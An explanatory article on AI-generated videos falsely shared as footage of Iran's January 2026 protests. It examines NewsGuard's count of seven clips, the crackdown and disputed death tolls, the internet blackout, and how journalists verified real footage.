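# AI-generated videos of the Iranian protests of January 2026, and NewsGuard's count of them

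## Background: the Iranian protests, NewsGuard and AI video

On 14 January 2026 the US company NewsGuard announced that it had identified seven AI-generated videos that social media users were presenting as footage of the protests in Iran. Some supported the protesters and others supported the government. The seven videos had drawn about 3.5 million views in total, Chopra (2026) reported for the news agency AFP in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*.

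An AI-generated video is a clip that software makes from a written prompt or a still image, without a camera recording of the event it appears to show. Platforms count views when they display or play a post, but each has its own rule for doing so. One person can account for several views, so the 3.5 million views are not a count of people. The labels "pro-government" and "anti-government" describe a post's message, not who ran the account, which is usually harder to determine.

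### The protests and the crackdown

The protests began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran's markets closed their shops over rising prices and the collapse of the rial, Iran's currency. By the second day, crowds were reportedly chanting "death to the dictator". The UK Home Office's *Iran* (2026), a bulletin of press reports and research on the unrest up to 28 January, includes a running count by two Washington research groups, the Institute for the Study of War and the Critical Threats Project. They recorded 31 protests on 31 December and 70 on 2 January, mostly in small and medium-sized towns. The protests then reached the big cities, and by 8 January, according to rights groups, they had spread to all 31 provinces. In their 9 January update, the two research groups logged 116 new protests, 20 of them with more than 1,000 people. Chopra describes the protests as the largest since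 the founding of the Islamic Republic in 1979.

The official response hardened as the crowds grew. On 31 December Iran's prosecutor-general still called the protests legitimate, but promised a "decisive response" to any attempt to create insecurity. On 3 January Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said that "rioters must be put in their place", and BBC-verified footage shows officers using more force from that day on. On 8 January the authorities cut almost all internet and telephone service (the blackout), and killings increased sharply that evening. Amnesty International, quoted in the Home Office bulletin, concluded that security forces on streets and rooftops had repeatedly fired rifles and shotguns at unarmed protesters, often at the head and torso. Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 21 people between 12 and 14 January, including witnesses, relatives and medical workers, and also found mass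 killings and many gunshot wounds to the head and torso.

The forces Amnesty named included the Basij, a paramilitary force within the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military branch that answers to the supreme leader. A Basij vehicle is the target in one of NewsGuard's seven clips.

The crackdown largely suppressed the protests. The two research groups counted 22 protests on 11 January, 14 on the 12th, seven on the 13th and none on the 14th, the day of NewsGuard's announcement. Those numbers are surely too low, since the blackout hid part of what happened, and people at a border crossing into Iraqi Kurdistan told the BBC that demonstrations had continued into that week. Still, the news about fake protest videos came out when the real protests were largely over, or at least out of sight. The government had also organised large rallies of its supporters on 12 January. This complicates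 any judgement about AI-generated clips of pro-government crowds, because a clip can be synthetic even though something like the scene took place.

Some protesters chanted for Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the shah overthrown in the 1979 revolution. The BBC verified videos of these chants. Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, later reported the arrest of 33 people it called leaders of monarchist groups on Instagram and Telegram. The chants show that Pahlavi had supporters in the crowds, but not how many.

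President Donald Trump had repeatedly talked about helping the protesters. On 14 January he said he had heard that the killings had stopped, and that he would "watch it and see" about the military action he had threatened. Iran's leaders treated the protests as a foreign plot, and Trump's statements fit that account. Khamenei had said on 9 January that saboteurs were destroying buildings to please Trump. The US and Israel struck Iran in the war that began on 28 February, about six weeks after NewsGuard's announcement.

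### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 3,000 to more than 30,000. The most detailed series comes from the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-registered association of Iranian rights advocates that counts only deaths it can corroborate. Its count stood at 29 on 5 January, before the worst of the shooting, according to *Rights groups say at least 25 dead in Iran protests* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. It had reached 3,919 by 18 January, according to an Associated Press story that PBS (2026) carried, and 6,221 by 27 January.

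HRANA's *The Crimson Winter* (2026), a report of roughly 1,350 pages on the first fifty days, gives a confirmed total of 7,007, made up of 6,488 protesters, 236 children, 76 other civilians and 207 members of military and government forces. A figure of "over 6,700" also circulated in April, for instance in Alimardani's *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (2026). It comes from the same count but includes only the protesters and children. HRANA had to screen its evidence for fabricated and AI-generated material, and the report covers that screening separately.

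A further 11,744 cases were still under review, but these cannot safely be added to the confirmed deaths. Between 27 January and the February report, the number of cases HRANA had under review fell by 5,347 while its confirmed total grew by only 786, so most of the cases that left review were apparently not confirmed as deaths. Israel National News had added cases under review to confirmed deaths in late January, arriving at 22,490.

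The Iranian government's statements about the death toll are hard to reconcile. On 17 January Khamenei acknowledged "several thousand" dead and blamed the United States, Euronews (2026) reported. The next day an unnamed Iranian official told Reuters that the authorities had verified at least 5,000 deaths, about 500 of them among security personnel. Yet the first official figure, released on 21 January, was 3,117. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) rejects that number. The Norway-based monitor's earlier count, in *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions*, was already higher than the government's figure and came from only 15 of the 31 provinces. When the government later published a list of names, the London-based broadcaster Iran International replied in *Thousands of protest deaths missing from Iran's official tally* (2026) that it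 had documented more than 6,000 deaths missing from the list.

Much higher estimates appeared within days of the crackdown. None has confirmation.

| Estimate | Date | Basis | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 12,000 | 13 January | Iran International, citing sources that included the Supreme National Security Council and the president's office | Home Office bulletin |
| 12,000 to 20,000 | 13 January | A source inside Iran who telephoned CBS News and described activists' tallies of reports from medical officials | Home Office bulletin |
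| Around 25,000 | 22 January | Extrapolation from the official figure | Iran Human Rights |
| More than 30,000 on 8 and 9 January alone | Late January | Two senior health ministry officials who spoke to *Time* magazine | Israel National News |

Three of the four estimates rely on people whom readers cannot identify. The fourth, an extrapolation, can be checked, but it is weak. It assumes that the authorities disclosed protest deaths at the same rate as executions. Over five years they had announced an average of 12% of the executions that Iran Human Rights recorded, so their count of 3,117 protest deaths would imply roughly 26,000. There is little reason to expect the same rate, because executions happen inside prisons, while street shootings happen in front of witnesses. HRANA's 7,007 is the best-documented total, but it is a minimum, and it is unknown how far the true number exceeds it.

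The timing of the deaths is clearer than their number. In September 2026 Iran Human Rights published a list of more than 4,200 dead whose identities it had documented. Of these, 3,356 died on 8 and 9 January, or 91% of the cases with a known date, according to the Radio Farda report republished by Gooya News as *سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه* (2026). Those were the first two days of the blackout, when the outside world had the least chance of seeing the violence.

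### NewsGuard and its critics

NewsGuard's main product is a set of reliability ratings for news outlets. Consumers and advertisers use its software to decide which websites to trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026). The company also sells to advertising agencies, which may want to keep their clients' advertisements off unreliable sites. Besides the ratings, it publishes reports on propaganda campaigns and misinformation, including its count of AI-generated videos of the Iranian protests. NewsGuard has a commercial reason to draw attention to bad information because it sells protection against it. That incentive is relevant when interpreting its totals, but it has no bearing on whether a particular clip is fake.

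The more common complaint is political. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, now chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote the same month that the company had led advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. In December he wrote that it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), an opinion piece that sides firmly with NewsGuard, traces the FTC's action to the conservative broadcaster Newsmax's displeasure with its rating.

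NewsGuard replies that it applies transparent, apolitical criteria, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. This reply is relevant, but both sides could complain even if NewsGuard favoured one of them. Settling the question would require comparing the ratings themselves.

The dispute turned legal on 20 May 2025, when the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records on its ratings, methods and communications. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* describes what followed. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, then asked the agency on 16 January 2026, two days after the Iran announcement, to withdraw the order. On 6 February, NewsGuard sued the FTC in federal court in Washington, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism. The suit also challenged a condition, imposed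 by the FTC on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, that in effect barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services.

The FTC denied that its demand was retaliation when it turned down NewsGuard's request in March. In court, it described its work as an antitrust investigation into collusion in digital advertising and accused NewsGuard of misrepresenting Ferguson's remarks, according to the case summary in Law360's *NEWSGUARD TECHNOLOGIES v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al*.

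On 16 April the FTC dropped the demand for records, saying it no longer needed them because it had settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, on terms much like Omnicom's. But the settlement also put more potential customers out of NewsGuard's reach. Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied a preliminary injunction against the FTC, ruling that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. At the appeal hearing, the judges questioned the company's lawyer about what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

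All of this concerns how NewsGuard grades news outlets and how advertisers use the grades. Judging whether a clip of a street in Iran was filmed or AI-generated is a different task, and outsiders can check that judgement against the clip. Political bias could still affect which clips the company looked for. However, the announcement covered fakes from both camps, and the anti-government ones included a clip flattering to Trump, so the company does not appear to have been protecting one side.

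### What AI video software could do by January 2026

The National (2026) reported that AI video tools had become more widely accessible in the months before the protests, and that some, such as OpenAI's Sora 2, could turn a few lines of text into close-to-realistic video. People could therefore make such clips without footage, film equipment or contact with anyone in Iran. NewsGuard's analyst Ines Chomnalez attributed the clips to "foreign social media users". The clips could pass as real at a glance on a phone, but some contained physical impossibilities that a careful viewer could find.

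An AI-enhanced image is a real photograph or video frame that someone has run through AI software, often to sharpen or smooth it. It shows a real person or event but contains detail that the software invented. Alimardani, who works on technology and human rights at the organisation WITNESS, gives two examples from April 2026. Trump shared a collage of real photographs of eight Iranian women, visibly retouched with AI. Iran's embassy in South Africa then mocked him with a grid of eight women whom software had made up entirely. Only the women in Trump's collage have cases that a researcher can look up. Alimardani notes that enhanced and generated images are getting harder to tell apart because ordinary photo-editing programs now have AI retouching built in, so more and more authentic pictures carry some trace of it.

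Plenty of false footage involves no AI. AFP's fact-checkers found a video filmed in Greece in November 2025 that users shared as footage of a demonstration in Iran, and a clip from Nepal that users said showed a protester tearing down an Iranian flag. Both are real recordings, so a count of AI-generated videos would exclude them, although viewers who believed the captions would have been just as misled.

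## What NewsGuard reported about the seven videos

The public description of the seven videos comes mainly from two news reports, Chopra's for AFP and The National's a day later. NewsGuard's index of reports has no entry for the protest videos, although NewsGuard later published a page tracking 151 false claims about the 2026 war.

Neither outlet lists all seven videos. Chopra explicitly includes one clip among them, in which women attack a Basij vehicle, and then describes AI-generated videos of protesters renaming streets after Trump and others of large pro-government rallies. Chopra uses the plural for both, so if all of these videos belong to the seven, they account for at least five, and the content of at most two is unknown.

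### Women attacking a Basij vehicle

NewsGuard described the X users who shared the Basij clip as anti-regime. One post drew nearly 720,000 views, about a fifth of the total for all seven videos. Other posts may have carried the clip, which would make its share larger. Neither outlet quotes a caption.

The National points out two artefacts, or visible errors left by AI software. Shards of glass appear from nowhere, and a person inside the van sits unmoved during the attack. The glass is the stronger evidence, because real shards come from a breaking pane, and neither a shaky phone nor heavy compression would add them to a recording. The passenger's stillness is odd, but a frightened person might sit still while people smash the windows. The National does not attribute either observation to NewsGuard, so the company's analysts may have had other grounds for their verdict.

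The outlets describe the scene slightly differently. Chopra mentions several women, while The National mentions one and calls the vehicle a police car in one place and a Basij vehicle in another. This may just be loose wording, or people could have been sharing more than one version of the clip.

### The "Trump St" sign

Anti-government users in the United States posted AI-generated videos on X and TikTok of Iranian protesters renaming streets after Trump. Chopra describes one in which a protester changes a street sign to "Trump St" while others cheer. The overlaid caption reads, "Iranian protestors are renaming the streets after Trump." The National describes a TikTok video, probably the same one, in which protesters hoist a sign for "Trump Street". Neither outlet gives a view count for it or points out a visible error.

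A protester in Tehran really had done something like this. Iran International's *Tehran protester symbolically renames street after Trump* (2026), published on 7 January, is a short item about a video that someone had sent the broadcaster. The man had put a sticker with Trump's name on a street sign the day before, according to Al Bawaba's *Iranian protester changes a street's name to 'President Trump'* (2026). The news outlet Zarin TV reported that the US State Department released the video on 8 January with a message of support for the Iranian people. The real video had therefore left Iran before the blackout, and the US government had publicized it about a week before NewsGuard's announcement.

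NewsGuard objected that users were posting AI-generated videos to make such acts "appear to be a widespread, nationwide phenomenon". This is a narrower complaint than saying the event never happened, and it fits the evidence better. Iran International had documented one man and one sign, but the caption on the "Trump St" clip describes, in the plural, something still going on.

The real event also makes the fake more persuasive. Someone who doubts the AI-generated clip and looks it up will find news reports that a protester did rename a street, and may conclude that the clip is genuine. But the clip shows a cheering crowd, while Iran International and Al Bawaba mention only one man. Viewers who take it for a second incident will also think that protesters rename streets more often than the reports show. Several such clips, each set in a different street, could make it seem that a movement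 was renaming streets, when the reports describe one man putting up a sticker.

This is awkward for a fact-checker who has to give a single verdict of true or false, because the recording is not real but at least one Iranian protester did rename a street after Trump. Nobody outside Iran could say with confidence how common this was, especially after 8 January.

There may well have been more than one genuine case. Holly Dagres, a senior fellow at the Washington Institute think tank, wrote on X on 7 January that she had seen "numerous videos" of Iranian protesters thanking Trump or renaming streets after him. The conservative US site RedState reproduced her post in *Watch as Iranians Rename Tehran Street for Trump Amid Protests* (2026). Dagres did not separate the two kinds of video, so it is unclear how many showed a street sign. Her post does suggest that gratitude towards Trump was a theme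 in real footage before AI-generated versions drew NewsGuard's attention. The AI-generated clip would not be evidence of any real renaming, however many there were.

NewsGuard's wording also attributes a purpose to the people who posted the clips. Their purpose is harder to establish than the fakery, particularly because the TikTok video carried a small notice that it was AI-generated. A user might have posted it as a joke or a tribute, or to get views.

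### The pro-government rallies

The published accounts give the least detail about the pro-government videos. Chopra reports that pro-government users shared AI-generated videos of large counter-protests throughout Iran, and The National describes the events shown as vast rallies in Iranian cities. Neither report identifies a platform, caption, view count or AI artefact for any of these videos.

DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined one such video on the same day, which may or may not be one of NewsGuard's seven. The video shows a huge crowd holding an enormous Iranian flag. Users posting in several languages, including Hindi and Arabic, presented it as a pro-government demonstration, and the Hindi text announced rallies in various Iranian cities. Many of the faces were indistinct, and at one point a person seemed to emerge from the flag. The German broadcaster concluded that the video was AI-generated.

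As with the street sign, there was a real event to exaggerate, the rallies of 12 January. DW found pictures of pro-government rallies easier to authenticate than pictures of the protests, because the rallies took place in the open and both state media and international photo agencies covered them. Farhad Souzanchi, editor-in-chief of the Canadian-run fact-checking site Factnameh, told DW that the authorities arranged these gatherings and supplied placards and transport. Proof that a rally happened is therefore weak evidence of how much support the government had. An AI-generated crowd can mislead viewers about that support, because its maker can choose how large and enthusiastic it looks.

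On 13 January Iran International (2026) reported that social media users were accusing state media of altering a video that promoted the rallies. That video was an official broadcast, separate from the clips that NewsGuard attributed to social media users.

Chomnalez told AFP that the foreign users behind the clips wanted to "advance their own narratives". Chopra's report places the users who posted the street-sign videos in the United States, but gives no location for those who posted the Basij clip or the rallies. Neither outlet explains how NewsGuard located any of the users. It is still reasonable to guess that most were foreign, because few people inside Iran could post that week.

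### How NewsGuard chooses, checks and counts

AFP and The National report the results of NewsGuard's search but not its method. The closest thing to a published method is NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process*, which explains how the company builds the catalogue of false claims it licenses to technology companies, governments and others.

Analysts monitor popular news sources, known publishers of false claims and state media. They set up extra "rapid response" monitoring for elections, armed conflicts and other events where they expect a lot of false information. When they find a suspicious claim, they mark it as under review and look for evidence in primary documents, credible reporting and the views of experts. They add the claim to the catalogue only if they can show it is clearly false. An analyst writes up the evidence, and several layers of editors check it. The entry records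 where the claim began and spread, and links to examples.

If NewsGuard handled the protest videos in this way, its totals depend on what it treated as a separate video and which posts it saved. The catalogue is organized by claim, and several videos can support the same claim. "Iranians are renaming streets after Trump" could be one entry with three clips under it. NewsGuard's announcement counted videos, so someone had to decide when a cropped or re-captioned copy was still the same video, and the rule for that is not public. The entries also contain examples of posts, not necessarily every post, so a total based on them would leave out any copies the analysts had not saved. That would fit The National's figure of "at least" 3.5 million views, though Chopra gives "some 3.5 million".

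NewsGuard has a general policy for deciding whether something is AI-generated, which covers its public reports and its newsletter, Reality Check. Analysts may use AI detectors, programs that estimate how likely it is that AI made a piece of content, but they never rely on them entirely, and a person always reviews the content. This guards against a detector's false alarms, but gives less protection when the reviewer is wrong too. The policy does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

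NewsGuard's other work gives a better idea of the evidence it accepts. In early January, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an image spread that appeared to show him in white pyjamas aboard a military cargo plane. Euronews reported that NewsGuard judged it AI-generated partly because the aircraft had two rows of passenger windows, which anyone can check by looking at the image. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Sadeghi, Howard and Lin (2025), in *Iranian State-Affiliated False Claims Tracker*, examined a photograph said to show a captured Israeli pilot. Using a reverse image search, they found that it was a 2021 photograph of a Chilean naval officer. They gave evidence against each false claim they discussed, but discussed only a selection of those they had found.

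The coverage of the seven protest videos gives readers less evidence they can check. A reader can look for the flying glass in the Basij clip, and the notice on the TikTok video is an admission by whoever added it. But the reader has to take NewsGuard's word about the rally videos, because an outsider could not repeat its check from the published descriptions. There is no particular reason to think the company was wrong, and DW's example shows that fakes of this kind existed.

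A week earlier, NewsGuard had listed seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos about the US operation in Venezuela, with more than 14 million views in under two days on X alone, according to an AFP report carried by RNZ (2026). Its published figure for Iran is less specific, covering "online platforms" without naming them or giving dates. The two totals therefore cannot show that the Venezuelan fakes were four times as popular. The Venezuelan list also included real pictures with false descriptions, while the Iranian one contained only AI-generated videos.

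Both lists have seven items. This may be a coincidence, but one would also expect it if analysts stop looking once they have enough good examples for a story.

### Why seven is not an estimate of the total

Neither news report covers how NewsGuard searched, how many of the seven videos were on each side, or how many views each had.

The announcement doesn't say how many of the videos were pro-government and how many were anti-government, so it doesn't show which camp faked more. If Chopra's plurals all refer to the seven, at least three videos were anti-government (the Basij clip and two or more street signs) and at least two were pro-government. The other two could be either, so the majority could be anti-government, by up to five to two, or pro-government, by four to three. Even a known split would be weak evidence about everything that people posted, because the seven videos were hand-picked.

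The seven videos had 3.5 million views in total, an average of 500,000 each, but a single post of the Basij clip had nearly 720,000. All the other posts together had about 2.8 million, and the figures don't show whether those views were spread evenly or came mostly from one other popular post.

The missing search method is the most serious gap, because we can't estimate how many AI-generated protest videos were in circulation without knowing what share of them the search would catch. If NewsGuard's analysts found 70% of them, there were about ten, and if they found 1%, there were about 700. The published accounts give no reason to favour either figure. The share would depend on the search terms, languages and platforms. For example, a search in English could easily miss a rally video with a Hindi caption.

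There is good evidence that NewsGuard's list was incomplete, or at least that its rules left out a great deal. DW's fact-check also covers an AI-generated video of a crowd marching at night with lit phones. One copy had more than 750,000 views. An Instagram user who said the protests had inspired her to make the video with AI tools had more than 60 million views on her own post. That is about 17 times NewsGuard's total for all seven videos, which therefore cannot include her post. NewsGuard may have missed the video, or it may have left out her post because she was open about using AI. Leaving it out for that reason would be defensible, but that one decision would have made the total many times smaller.

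The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) also concluded that people had widely used AI to produce false footage of the protesters and to earn money from it. It gives no count of its own.

A rough estimate of the total would be possible if two organisations searched independently and published their lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. They then multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of animals in both. NewsGuard found seven videos and DW described two. If one video were on both lists, the formula would give 14. If both of DW's were among NewsGuard's seven, it would give seven, and with no overlap it would give no finite answer. The overlap is unknown, and lists this short would make the result very unreliable anyway. Fact-checkers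 also tend to pick up videos that have already spread widely, so two lists could match closely and still miss hundreds of clips that few people had watched.

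## How the internet blackout made real footage scarce

During the first days of the protests, Iranians posted hundreds of videos and regularly spoke to journalists abroad, according to BBC reporting collected in the Home Office bulletin. On the evening of 8 January, the authorities closed almost every channel Iranians had used to share this material.

### Cutting the connection

Nearly all internet traffic between Iran and the outside world passes through the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). Mobile operators and home internet providers depend on it for foreign connections, so the government can take the country offline from a single point without ordering each provider to disconnect. A second, older gateway mainly serves universities.

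Before the blackout, from 29 December, users in Tehran and several provincial cities reported local outages, very slow service and trouble with the virtual private networks (VPNs) that many Iranians use to get round censorship. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) points out that national traffic statistics can miss such local measures. A phone could show a connection while its apps failed to load.

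At 15:12 Tehran time on 8 January, TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes, the announcements that tell other networks where to send traffic. Few Iranians would have noticed, because IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems, normally carries less than 1% of the traffic entering the country, according to *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026). The main cut began at 20:00. Data from the web-traffic company Cloudflare show that total traffic fell by nearly 90% in half an hour, with losses at the mobile operators MCCI and Irancell and at the fixed-line provider TCI (Belson, 2026, *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*). Iran was offline by 22:15, according to Kentik's *Iran Goes Dark as Government Cuts Itself Off from Internet* (2026).

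For the main cut, TIC left most routes in the older system, IPv4, in place and discarded the traffic at the border. Iranian addresses still appeared reachable from other networks, but almost nothing sent to them arrived. Madory explains that keeping the routes allowed the authorities to let approved users through and block everyone else. If TIC had withdrawn all the routes, nobody in Iran could have gone online, as happened in Egypt in January 2011.

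Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found further signs that the internet was cut off centrally. Between 7 and 16 January, the number of devices visible from abroad fell by 98.7% at the state telecom company, 95.5% at commercial internet providers and 94.4% on mobile networks. Companies acting separately would be unlikely to produce such similar drops.

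The authorities also shut down the National Information Network, Iran's domestic system of websites and services, along with mobile phones, landlines and the special SIM cards that give privileged users unrestricted access. The domestic network had stayed up during the shutdowns of November 2019 and June 2025, according to a technical analysis of 14 January, also titled *Iran*, that draws on data from several monitoring groups. Without the domestic network, people could not use an Iranian app to send a video to a friend in another city who might have a better connection. The authorities took several days to restore it. Outgoing international calls resumed on 13 January, but text messages were still blocked on the 16th.

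### Jamming Starlink

Earlier blackouts had left openings for VPNs and peer-to-peer networks. This one was the closest Iran had come to a total shutdown, according to Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026). The main way out was Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, whose terminals connect directly to satellites, bypassing TIC. Owning a terminal is punishable by six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten by up to ten years, according to *Iran could be blocking Starlink during internet blackout* (Desmarais, 2026).

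The authorities apparently used jamming and GPS spoofing to attack the signal. Jammers transmit noise on the frequencies the terminals use, and operators seem to have moved mobile jammers between neighbourhoods. GPS spoofing feeds a terminal false positioning signals, which interferes with its connection to the satellites.

It is uncertain how well this worked. The internet researcher Amir Rashidi said that the disruption rose from about 30% of Starlink traffic to more than 80% by around 10 pm, according to IranWire's *Iran Disables Musk’s Starlink Internet Network*. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* notes that his 80% figure rests on anonymous reports from users in Iran. The rights group Filterwatch reported losses of up to 40% in parts of Tehran. The log of a single terminal showed a steady 20% loss over 24 minutes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing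 targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026). The log is the most direct evidence of interference, but it doesn't show how widespread the problem was because it covers only one terminal.

Desmarais explains that at 40% loss, short messages still get through, but web browsing and video calls fail. Someone who had filmed a shooting might therefore be able to send a description but not the video. But Alimardani told BBC Persian that jamming had not stopped people from using Starlink, and that this was why the authorities were confiscating terminals.

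### How much was left, and when service returned

In January, *Dispatch* (2026), from Eurovision News Spotlight, a verification network of European broadcasters, put Iran's internet connectivity at about 1% of normal. Other figures differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Date | Level | What it measures | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Below 0.01% of the earlier peak | Traffic from Iran to Cloudflare | Belson |
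| After 8 January | About 3% | Response to test signals from abroad | Aceto and colleagues |
| 17 January | About 2% of normal | Overall connectivity, by the monitoring group NetBlocks | Home Office bulletin |
| From 26 January | About 25% of the level before the shutdown | Traffic volume | Aceto and colleagues |
| 1 March | About 1% of normal | Overall connectivity, a day after the second cut | Aceto and colleagues |

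Some of the surviving connections probably belonged to government bodies and other approved users, so the 1% and 3% figures can't be taken as the share of Iranians who could post a video.

A small rise in traffic on 18 January soon faded. Access returned more widely between 25 and 28 January, depending on the measure, but only to permitted services. Aceto and colleagues report that these included Google, Gmail, app stores, maps and ChatGPT. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X still required circumvention tools, and WhatsApp no longer worked, though it generally had before the shutdown. The easing therefore helped people who needed email or maps much more than people who wanted to share protest footage.

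The authorities cut the country off again on 28 February, when the war began. President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered them to restore service on 25 May, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka detected the change the next day. They count 86 days of shutdown from 1 March, while *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) gives 88. The difference seems to come mostly from the starting date. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that in late June users still complained of slower service than before and found Instagram and TikTok extremely difficult to reach, even through a VPN.

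### From a phone in Iran to a foreign newsroom

Some real footage got out. The best-documented examples are videos of a mortuary at Kahrizak, south of Tehran, where families searched for relatives among the dead.

Recording in places the authorities regard as security facilities was dangerous, because they ban phones there. People also took a risk by keeping footage on their phones. A person near Tehran told BBC Persian about "checkpoints in every block", where security forces inspected the phones of people in cars.

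People then had to find a connection to send their footage. In GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran’s Protest Crackdown* (2026), Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify described brief periods of half an hour to an hour when some people got online and sent as much as they could. A few people had Starlink, and others tried foreign networks near the border. One person who sent images from Kahrizak had travelled nearly 1,000 kilometres to a border area to get online, according to Sinaiee (2026), in *Fragments of carnage in Iran emerge under blackout*. CBS News reported a journey of about 600 miles to upload a video, which may well be the same journey, since the distances match.

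Many of the Kahrizak videos reached the public through Vahid Online, the account of a US-based Iranian activist who has documented protests since 2009, mainly with footage that people in Iran send him. On 11 January he posted 12 of them, with a note that someone who had recently left Iran had brought them out. He told Eurovision News Spotlight for *Inside Kahrizak* that the person who shared the videos with him said they came from a friend. It was unclear whether the friend existed or the sender had filmed the videos and wanted to stay anonymous. Such caution protects witnesses, but newsrooms often can't question the person who filmed and have to judge the footage mostly by what is visible in it.

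### What journalists could still verify

Journalists had many details to check in the footage from Kahrizak. BBC Verify matched the mortuary's exterior and a nearby warehouse to satellite images, according to its report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline. Eurovision News Spotlight compared the building with an architectural rendering and noticed that a logo on a body bag resembled that of Tehran's main cemetery. In one video, a screen displayed photographs of the dead, each dated 9 January.

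BBC Verify also found that two of the videos had not appeared online before 10 January. This helps rule out recycled footage, but it is weaker evidence than the date on the screen, since a video can stay on a phone long before anyone posts it. The state broadcaster then sent a reporter to the same site and blamed "rioters" for the killings. Both the government and its opponents had now shown the bodies, though they disagreed about who was responsible.

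Sardarizadeh's team counted about 186 bodies in one video and 178 in another. The same bodies may appear in both, so adding the counts could overstate the total. Human Rights Watch counted at least 400 across several videos and considered that an undercount. The BBC also obtained 392 photographs from inside the mortuary and distinguished 326 people in them, some of whom appeared two or three times. The journalists could read 28 names. By the time they published, they had matched five of these with names of the dead circulating on social media.

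Checks like these could be fast. The first Kahrizak video appeared on Saturday 10 January, and AFP authenticated its location the next day, according to Malay Mail's *Video shows bodies piling outside Tehran morgue* (2026). Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) reports that Vahid Online posted three more videos late on 14 January and that journalists had verified the pictures by the 15th. By then they had earlier footage for comparison, and they matched the brickwork, a blue sheet, a bare tree near a truck, and a worker wearing the same grey trousers and dark jacket, but they could not verify the sound.

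Getting footage out could take far longer than checking it. The BBC analysed videos of bodies at Tehranpars Hospital, probably filmed on 8 and 9 January, only in late January, according to The New Arab's *Bodies piled up at Iran hospital after protest crackdown*. Such delays also made videos harder to date. Before the blackout, Sardarizadeh's team had tracked new videos day by day, so a clip's first appearance was a good guide to when it was filmed, but afterwards a newly posted video could be weeks old.

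BBC Verify had verified footage of protests in more than 50 towns and cities by 6 January, 68 by the 14th and 71 by the 21st. HRANA, whose count was not limited to places with verified video, had recorded protests in 201 cities by 27 January. Even if the two groups define a city somewhat differently, most places with reported protests had no footage that the BBC could confirm.

The testimonies and videos that reached BBC Persian came mainly from larger cities such as Tehran, Mashhad and Shiraz, where more people had Starlink. Little came from small towns, although many of the early deaths had occurred there.

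### Government rallies and recycled footage

Souzanchi of Factnameh told DW that protest videos were very hard to verify because checkers need to cross-reference them with other material. Government rallies were held openly and widely photographed, so footage of them was easier to verify, although Iran International reported doubts about one state-media rally video. A newsroom that applied the same standard to everyone could therefore end up with more confirmed pictures of the government's supporters than of its opponents.

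The domestic press could not correct this. Iran International reported that hundreds of newspapers had stopped publishing. According to Reporters Without Borders, the Telegram channel of Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, was publishing again by noon on 9 January, and its protest coverage consisted of official propaganda.

People abroad who wanted to see the protests found old and foreign videos as well as AI-generated ones. The clip from Greece that AFP identified was only two months old. The Nepalese one circulated on X with a Spanish caption claiming that protesters had seized a headquarters of the Revolutionary Guards and lowered the flag. DW used a reverse image search to find earlier copies and traced the scene to protests in Nepal in September 2025. Older captions identified the building as the headquarters of the Communist Party of Nepal. The people in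 the video were wearing summer clothes, although the Iranian protests took place in winter.

A third clip showed a real act of protest, but it was filmed in Canada. A woman lights a cigarette from a burning photograph of Khamenei, and one Instagram caption placed her "in the middle of a Tehran winter". That post had more than 920,000 views, more than any post of the Basij clip that AFP mentioned, although the two platforms may count views differently. DW recognised the building behind her as a library in Richmond Hill, near Toronto. The woman, an Iranian exile, had never claimed to be in Iran. According to the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026), she posted the video on 9 January, when very few people in Iran could post anything. A viewer who knew about the blackout therefore had a reason to doubt the caption, even without recognising the library.

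Old or unrelated video was the main kind of misleading material Sardarizadeh's team dealt with in January. He blamed "engagement farmers", people who post unverified material on a big story to attract clicks. Reusing a video takes even less work than generating one, and the reused video has no AI artefacts for a sceptical viewer to find.

### Did the blackout cause the fakes?

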